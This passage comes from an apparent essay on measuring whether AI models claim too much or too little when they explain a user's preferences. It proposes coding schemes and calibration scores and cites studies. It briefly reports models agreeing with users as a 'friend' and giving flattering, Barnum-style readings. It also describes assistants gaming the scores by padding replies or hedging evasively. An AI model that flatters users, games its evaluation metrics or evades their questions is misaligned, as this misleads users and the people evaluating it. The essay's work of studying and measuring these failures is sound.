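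Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about hard cases. I think the flat-hunter's question is a moderately hard case, because honesty about uncertainty can conflict with helpfulness. A model may also fail to follow the guidance. OpenAI wrote in March that its released models didn't yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text. In its own tests against earlier versions of the Spec, OpenAI put compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole Spec and don't show how the models handle questions like this one.

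Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces as a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company wants, with the reasons behind them. Anthropic uses it in training and warns that Claude's answers may not always conform to it. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. An approach based on character relies more on the model's judgment in cases no rule covers. Claude used that judgment well in its reply about the supposedly clingy text messages, where it gave a plain verdict and kept to what was in the chat.

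### When humility becomes evasion

A user who asks a simple question may not want averages, caveats and six imaginary pairs of flats. An assistant trained to avoid overclaiming could also learn that the safest reply is one that says nothing. It might tell the flat-hunter:

"Many things could be shaping your preference, from past experience to personality. Only you can know what old buildings mean to you. It may help to think about what you look for in a home."

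Nothing in that reply is false, but it ignores eight flats' worth of notes. It would suit any user with any preference, which is also what was wrong with Forer's personality sketch. The tendency may be hard to avoid, because when Cheng and colleagues strengthened a model's assumption that the user wanted objectivity, its answers became vaguer. A better reply would be:

"You mostly prefer the bright flats. The four bright ones average 8 and the four dark ones 4.5, and you gave number 5, the dark old flat, only a 5. High ceilings may be part of it, since all three bright old flats have them. I can't tell from your notes why either would matter to you, or whether the time of day made a difference. If number 6 had high ceilings and nothing else changed, would you still give it a 7?"

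This reply answers the question in its first sentence. It leaves the cause as uncertain as the vague reply does, but limits the uncertainty to what the notes don't cover. It also needs only one question and no formal test. The six pairs are for someone who wants to investigate further, perhaps because they are about to pay £150 a month more.

Asking a question can also be a way to avoid answering. In one of the sessions that Baldo and colleagues used, a client said their marriage had recently ended and they felt very low and anxious. The human therapist suggested starting with the depression. Of 16 replies that models wrote at the same point, 14 only asked for more information, such as how long ago the divorce had happened. Some of those questions were reasonable, but an assistant that answers every "why" with another question leaves all the work to the user. The flat-hunter, for example,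 has already supplied a table that the assistant could use.

A more serious objection is that a speculative idea can be valuable. A friend might say, "You loved your gran's place, maybe it's that", and the flat-hunter might see something they had missed. An assistant that never went beyond the evidence couldn't help in this way. I think the procedure allows such an idea, provided that the user has mentioned the grandmother's house and the assistant presents the idea as a guess. It could say, "You once told me you spent summers at your grandmother's cottage. I have no evidence that it's connected, but do you think it could be?" Even then, a "yes" is weak evidence, for the reasons given in the last section. The assistant can let the user enjoy the idea without recording it as the cause.

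If the flat-hunter keeps asking "No, but why really?", the assistant can say that it still doesn't know and say what information would help, such as the times of the viewings.

Other questions need little hedging. If the flat-hunter asks, "Is it just that the old ones are cheaper?", the assistant should say, "No, they cost £150 a month more on average." If they ask why they can't sleep and mention four coffees after dinner, "Probably the coffee" is a good reply. General knowledge is enough here, because caffeine is known to keep people awake and the user has said how much they drank and when. Suggesting stress about the move as another cause, or proposing a test over six evenings with and without coffee, would only delay the useful advice.

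## How to measure whether an assistant claims too much or too little

The childhood reply claims too much about the flat-hunter, and "only you can know what old buildings mean to you" claims too little. Two replies are easy to judge by eye, but comparing two assistants takes hundreds of replies and a rule that different people can apply the same way. That rule has to start from what would make a claim about somebody's mind true.

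### Four standards of truth

Suppose an assistant says, "You like those flats because of the light." Researchers could check this in four ways.

| Standard | How it would test the claim | What it misses | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's agreement | Ask the user whether it's right | Causes the user can't see | Common in studies of AI |
| Later behaviour | See whether the user picks the next bright flat | Wrong causes that predict the same choice | Run for predictions, but not for explanations of one person's preferences |
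| Weights fitted to choices | Fit weights to a hundred choices and see whether light has a large one | Anything the options' descriptions leave out, and why light matters | Run on people's own reports and on paid observers |
| Randomized influences | Brighten some flats' photographs by chance and compare the marks | Influences nobody thought to vary | Run on people's own reports; a proposal for assistants |

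The user's agreement is easy to collect, and for some claims it is the best standard available. If an assistant says the user sounds discouraged and the user says they aren't, few observers are better placed than the user to judge. Agreement is a much poorer standard for claims about causes, as the stocking experiment showed.

Users may also change their answers after seeing the assistant's. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) compared people's ratings of their own traits with ratings that an AI had inferred from traces of their work. In 99 of 411 comparisons, people looked for a compromise between the two. Some had good reason to, because the AI's examples reminded them of things they had done and forgotten. But a researcher who treats the revised rating as the truth gives the AI credit for being persuasive. Researchers can avoid this by asking users for their own answers first and keeping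 those answers.

A user's feeling of being understood is even weaker evidence. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), an AI interviewed people about their taste in images, and they then filled in a questionnaire with items such as whether the AI had understood their preferences well. The study concludes that the interviews deepened people's understanding of their preferences and the reasons behind them, but people could have given the same answers after hearing a convincing, invented explanation.

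People may also approve of a reply without noticing what it claims. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts once with no special instructions, once as a friend and once as a therapist. It agreed with the writer's account of what had caused the trouble or who was in the wrong most often as a friend and least often as a therapist. Raters without clinical training found the versions similarly helpful. When asked to look for this kind of agreement, they caught only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had identified. They were reading strangers' posts, so the result doesn't show what the writers would have noticed.

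People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves (the Barnum effect), so a score that counts only agreement favours such descriptions. Forer's students all received the same personality sketch and accepted about 77% of it. An assistant that copied the sketch would outscore one that made ten specific claims about a user and got seven right.

Flattery is less likely to sway a user's later choices than their opinion of an explanation, but researchers can't use those choices to separate causes that predict the same choice. If the assistant has already explained a user's taste in flats, the user may also choose a flat to fit the explanation, so researchers should record the assistant's prediction and hide it until the user has chosen.

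An evaluator can check a claim such as "light counted for more than rent" by fitting weights to the user's choices, as Morris and colleagues did to check people's own reports. But this method needs more varied choices than a real search for a flat provides, and it can't detect an influence that nobody listed, such as the weather.

Randomized influences fill that gap. Suppose a property website shows the flat-hunter 40 listings and brightens the photographs of 20 chosen at random. The flat-hunter gives the brightened listings an average mark of 6.8 and the others 5.6. Because the selection was random, the brightening is the most likely cause of the difference, whatever the flat-hunter believes. An assistant that sees the marks and attributes the difference to the kitchens has missed the likely cause.

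Forty marks from one person are too few for a precise estimate. If marks within each group have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the 95% range for the true effect on this user runs from roughly 0 to 2.4. With 160 listings, it would run from 0.6 to 1.8. Pooling many users would give a precise answer sooner, but only about the average user, and the stocking experiment had the same limit. Researchers can avoid the problem by making up the choices, as Zhu and colleagues did with their synthetic gamblers, but then the explanation has no real person's mind to describe.

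Different claims need different standards. The user is the best judge of whether they are discouraged, and anyone can check a pattern by counting the marks. A claim about how much light matters to the user's preferences needs fitted weights, and a claim about an influence the user never noticed needs an experiment.

### Explanations written for someone else

People's agreement with an explanation is much more informative if researchers know how readily the same people accept explanations written for someone else. Researchers could recruit 200 people looking for a flat, have an assistant explain each person's preferences, and show each participant the explanation written for them and one written for another participant, in random order. The two explanations would need to match in length and tone, and neither could include identifying details, such as a particular flat. Participants would rate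 both before learning which was which.

If people accept 80% of their own explanations and 70% of a stranger's, most of that acceptance doesn't depend on whose explanation it is. A user's agreement would multiply the odds that an explanation belongs to them by 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14, using the same odds calculation as for "that's so true" earlier. If they accepted only 20% of a stranger's, it would multiply the odds by 4.

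A small gap wouldn't prove the explanations false, because many people like light and a stranger's explanation may also be true of the reader. Researchers could reduce this problem by pairing people whose marks follow different features and asking each person which of the two explanations was written for them. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

Nobody seems to have run this control on an assistant's explanations of preferences. Lee and colleagues' design comes closest, but it included no genuine predictions for comparison.

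A simpler version of this test can be run without users. A coder reads one explanation and four people's notes, then tries to pick the notes the explanation was based on. The reply about light would match only notes in which the marks vary with the light, while the childhood reply would match the notes of anyone who liked old buildings. This is also a proposal, and it tests only whether an explanation is specific, since an assistant could describe one user's notes in detail and still get the cause wrong.

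### Scoring a reply claim by claim

A single mark for a whole reply hides too much, because a reply can count the flats correctly in one sentence and invent a childhood in the next. Researchers can instead split it into claims about the user's mind and code each one for type (feeling, pattern or cause), for its support in the chat and for the certainty of its wording. One possible scale is:

| Points | Support in the chat | Certainty of the wording |
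|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing supports it, or the notes contradict it | The assistant admits it has no evidence |
| 1 | It fits, but rival claims fit as well | "May", "could", "perhaps" |
| 2 | The evidence favours it over its rivals | "Probably", "you sound" |
| 3 | The user said it, or anyone can count it | A plain statement |

Subtracting support from certainty gives a positive number when the assistant claims too much and a negative number when it claims too little. Here is an imaginary reply to the flat-hunter, who also wrote, "Number 8 was dark again. Back to the listings, I suppose."

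| Claim | Type | Certainty | Support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You mark old buildings higher on average. | Pattern | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Every bright flat got a higher mark than every dark one. | Pattern | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| You never warm to a new building. | Pattern | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| You may have liked number 7 best. | Feeling | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| You sound discouraged after number 8. | Feeling | 2 | 2 | 0 |
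| You're frightened of choosing wrongly. | Feeling | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Light may be part of the reason. | Cause | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High ceilings may be part of it too. | Cause | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Old buildings stand for the safety of your childhood home. | Cause | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| You probably distrust anything modern as well. | Cause | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Five claims match their evidence. Four are too strong, by 11 points in total, and one is too weak, by 2. Understating claim 7 doesn't make up for inventing a childhood, so the two totals should stay separate.

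An assistant could lower its share of overclaims by padding its replies. Adding ten accurate remarks about the marks would cut the share from 40% to 20% without removing the claim about the childhood home. Padding would not reduce the number of unsupported causes per reply, which is two here.

An assistant can also score well by being evasive. The reply "Many things could be shaping your preference" makes no definite claim, so it can't overclaim. To catch such replies, coders would have to list in advance what the notes support, such as the match between marks and light, the overlap between light and ceilings, and the low mark for the dark old flat, all of which this reply omits.

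The full scheme is a proposal, though researchers have used its parts. Fong and colleagues coded the certainty of explanations as possible, likely or highly certain, and a language model's codes agreed well with two psychologists' (0.82, where 1 is perfect). *DialToM* (2026) compares an AI's reading of a speaker with a person's, and gives separate marks for naming the same mental state, tracing it to the same evidence and being equally specific. Separate marks would show when an assistant correctly says that the flat-hunter is discouraged but wrongly blames the rent.

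Coders may disagree about how to label the same reply. The psychologists who labelled therapists' turns agreed only modestly, at 0.45, on what counts as an interpretation. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found median agreement of 0.29 among three experts on a code also called interpretation, but defined there as whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings. The experts reached 0.76 on whether a reply explored the person's experiences, which coders can often judge by spotting a question. Kumar and colleagues argue that coders agree less when they have to judge intentions that a transcript can't show.

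"Which message supports this claim?" is probably a better question for coders than "Is this an interpretation?", because a second coder can look up the message. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), reviewers similarly highlighted the words in each reply that justified a code. The paper's 20 codes for emotional-support conversations include one for assumptions about the user and one for tentativeness. Reviewers matched the experts' codes 78.8% of the time, but for six of the 20 codes, neighbouring answers could also count as a match.

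Coding can be reliable even when replies are split into small pieces. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), three raters labelled tactics such as giving advice in 787 sentences by people and GPT-4 Turbo, with agreement of 0.78. The drop to 0.45 for interpretations probably has more to do with the concept of an interpretation than with the size of the unit.

Coding thousands of replies would require a language model. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a template. The researchers defined eight behaviours narrowly, such as an AI's claim to have emotions, and asked a model three separate times whether each reply contained each behaviour. The majority answer agreed with a human's 92.4% of the time overall, and between 83.1% and 98.9% of the time for individual behaviours, though only one person did the checking. None of the eight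 behaviours concerned the user's mind. A model can spot "I feel sad" without reading the rest of the chat, but it needs the user's notes to code whether a claim about the user's mind is supported.

A study may have to drop codes that show too little agreement. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), an audit of chatbots' replies about suicidal thoughts, compared a model's codes with a human's on 111 replies and left the codes with too little agreement out of its analysis. One of those had reached 0.54, so a code for interpretations at 0.45 would presumably have been left out too.

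### From confidence to a score

Coding shows whether a claim goes beyond the chat, but not whether it is true. Once researchers have a way to determine which claims are true, they can also check calibration, for example whether claims made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes:

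Brier = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of claims, pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. Suppose an assistant makes five guesses about the flat-hunter:

| Guess | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers bright flats | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Would pay £100 more for high ceilings | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
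| Dislikes busy streets | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Wants a shorter commute | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Wants to move before winter | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The squared differences add up to 1.00, so the Brier score is 0.20. Nearly half of it comes from the busy streets, where the assistant was fairly confident and wrong.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honesty about uncertainty. An assistant that believes a claim is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it says so, and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score for this reason. It also counts refusals, because a model that refuses hard questions would otherwise look better calibrated than it is. Its questions all had four options, so it could score a refusal as a random pick with 25% confidence. This method doesn't suit questions like "Why do I like old buildings?", which have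 no fixed list of options and for which "I can't tell" is sometimes the right answer.

### Confidence in guesses about real users

Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, tested a system that attaches a confidence to each guess about a person. It works in a loop:

1. It reads something the user has done on a computer, such as an email or a series of screenshots.
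2. A language model explains what this suggests, then writes a guess about the user, such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing."
3. The model gives the guess a confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system looks up earlier guesses on the same subject.
5. It rewrites them and changes their confidence in the light of the new evidence.

In the researchers' example, the guess about ice cream starts with a confidence of 6. After the user sends a colleague a recipe during a meeting, the guess becomes "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

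For the main test, 18 people gave the system their last 200 emails. Each person judged whether ten of its guesses were accurate, along with 20 guesses from two simpler versions. They judged 76% of the full system's guesses accurate, and its Brier score was 0.17. Most of its calibration error came from underconfidence, and every guess with a confidence of 10 was judged accurate. Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence because an overconfident system might treat a wrong guess about what a user wants as correct.

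A score of 0.17 is less impressive than it looks. A system that gave every guess a probability of 76% would score

0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² ≈ 0.18

without distinguishing one guess from another. The margin of error on the real score was 0.03, so the study can't establish that the system did better than this. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the constant guesser has to know the 76% in advance.

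*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses a measure that makes the comparison explicit, the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score from always stating the average)

A perfect system scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. The email test comes out at about 0.06.

In a second test, the system monitored five people's screens for five days. The participants accepted 79% of its guesses, but its Brier score was 0.28, which gives a skill of about −0.7. Giving every guess a probability of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25, and giving every guess 45% would have scored the same 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless describe these guesses as calibrated too, and again attribute the error to underconfidence.

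The 76% also depends on which guesses the system made. For example, participants accepted the statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, "including the possible loss of money", which would suit almost anyone with savings. The rate is about the same as for Forer's sketch. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that accurate guesses can be trivial. The two simpler versions of the system were about as accurate as the full one, but people who ranked the guesses preferred those from the full system, so the accuracy rates did not reflect a difference that users could see.

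One participant's system had based a fairly confident guess about their interests on a phishing email, a mistake only the participant could have caught. For other guesses, such as that a participant was unhappy with their job, the participant's confirmation may still be the best evidence available, but it would be much weaker evidence for a claim about why they were unhappy.

### Telling true claims from false ones

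Researchers therefore also need to test discrimination, which is whether the assistant is more confident in its true claims than in its false ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. In the flat-hunter example, three true guesses and two false ones make six true-false pairs. The true guess has the higher confidence in four of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. An assistant that always says 76% scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every pair is a tie.

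The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out. A common alternative, the expected calibration error, groups claims by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It doesn't measure discrimination, so a system that always reports 76% confidence and is right 76% of the time gets a perfect score.

The underconfidence that Shaikh and colleagues found may not carry over to explanations. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Guessing from someone's inbox that they travel often is fairly easy. Naming the cause of a preference is hard, so overconfidence seems more likely there, but nobody has measured it.

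*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model could have the best possible Brier score and still mislead people through its wording. An assistant might give the childhood-home explanation a probability of 0.2 but write, "Old buildings represent the safety of your childhood home." Researchers could ask readers what probability each sentence conveys and score that number instead of the assistant's own. This method is a proposal, and readers will interpret "probably" differently.

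Even an assistant with good confidence estimates can answer too readily. Kumaran and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with the option of not answering. The models tended to decline when their confidence fell below some level, and when the researchers artificially raised the confidence signal inside one model, it declined less often. An assistant that claims too much may therefore have too much confidence in its answers, or it may answer despite low confidence, and a test that records only the final replies can't distinguish the two.

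### The same question with and without the evidence

An assistant that always hedges will rarely overclaim. To expose it, researchers can ask one question several times and change only the evidence. For "Why do I keep preferring the old buildings?", three sets of notes would do:

| Notes | Good answer | An assistant that always explains | An assistant that always hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 flats with every mix of light, ceilings and age, in which the old ones are more often bright and the marks follow light alone | "Your marks follow the light." | Right | Wrong |
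| The original flats without number 6, so that every bright flat has high ceilings and no dark one does | "It could be the light or the ceilings. Your notes can't separate them." | Wrong | Right |
| Old and new flats with the same average mark | "Your marks don't show a preference for old buildings." | Wrong | Wrong |

The hedging assistant fails on the last set because "many things could be shaping your preference" assumes the user has a preference that the marks don't show. The good answer doesn't rule out such a preference, since the user may have one that these flats didn't reveal.

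Averaging the three results would give both bad assistants 33%, and including more unanswerable questions would make the hedger look better. Scoring each assistant by its worst result gives both zero. The same design works for simpler questions, such as "Why can't I sleep?" with and without the four coffees.

No published study seems to have run all three versions on questions about users' own preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, ran the first two on artificial preferences. They gave ranked lists of items to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b, then asked questions that the lists either did or didn't settle.

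One task was to compare bundles of items. Suppose the flat-hunter ranks light first, then high ceilings, a short commute and low rent, and values each independently of the others. A flat with light and a short commute then beats one with high ceilings and low rent, because light ranks above ceilings and the commute ranks above rent. But the ranking can't settle the choice between a flat with light and low rent and one with high ceilings and a short commute. That depends on how much more the light matters than the ceilings, which a ranking doesn't show.

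The models were right 85% to 100% of the time when the list was enough to decide the comparison, but when it wasn't, they said so in 0% to 20% of cases. They nearly always picked the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. That rule would suit someone who values light above everything else combined, but the models had no evidence that the person did.

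A model that states its assumption has arguably done nothing wrong. Hosseini and colleagues therefore scored some of the answers again, accepting any that said the rule was an assumption. No model's accuracy rose by more than 17 percentage points, because most answers applied the rule without calling it an assumption. Letting the models write code didn't help either, since they built the same assumption into their programs.

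In another task, the models saw a set of comparisons such as "A over B" and "B over C" and had to work out whether one item beat another. Without answer options, Claude almost never recognised the unanswerable questions. With multiple-choice answers that included "not enough information to decide", it recognised nearly all of them, but its accuracy on a set of answerable questions fell from 100% to 33%. A study that used only unanswerable questions would have reported a large improvement and missed this drop in accuracy.

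Users don't normally give an assistant a list of answers to choose from, so a test of the flat-hunter's question should let it reply in its own words. Hosseini and colleagues tested only models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also used questions with exact answers that a program could check. With a real person's preferences, researchers would need the coding scheme to decide whether "it's mostly the light, I think" counts as an answer or a hedge.

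Researchers can also hold the evidence fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. Fong and colleagues repeated their questions about other people's ambiguous behaviour, and also added a few sentences in which the user described symptoms of depression or social anxiety. When the user described symptoms of depression, the share of negative explanations in the first reply rose from 30% to 39%, but the models became slightly more positive about how the other person saw the user.

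For the flat-hunter, the equivalent would be to add "I've been feeling low lately" to the notes on the eight viewings. Low mood might have pulled all the marks down, so an assistant could reasonably mention it. But unless the mood varied from viewing to viewing, it can't explain why the bright flats did better. An assistant that now attributes the preference for old buildings to sadness is relying on the added sentence instead of the marks. This test is also a proposal, and it would take little work because it needs only the same notes with and without one sentence.
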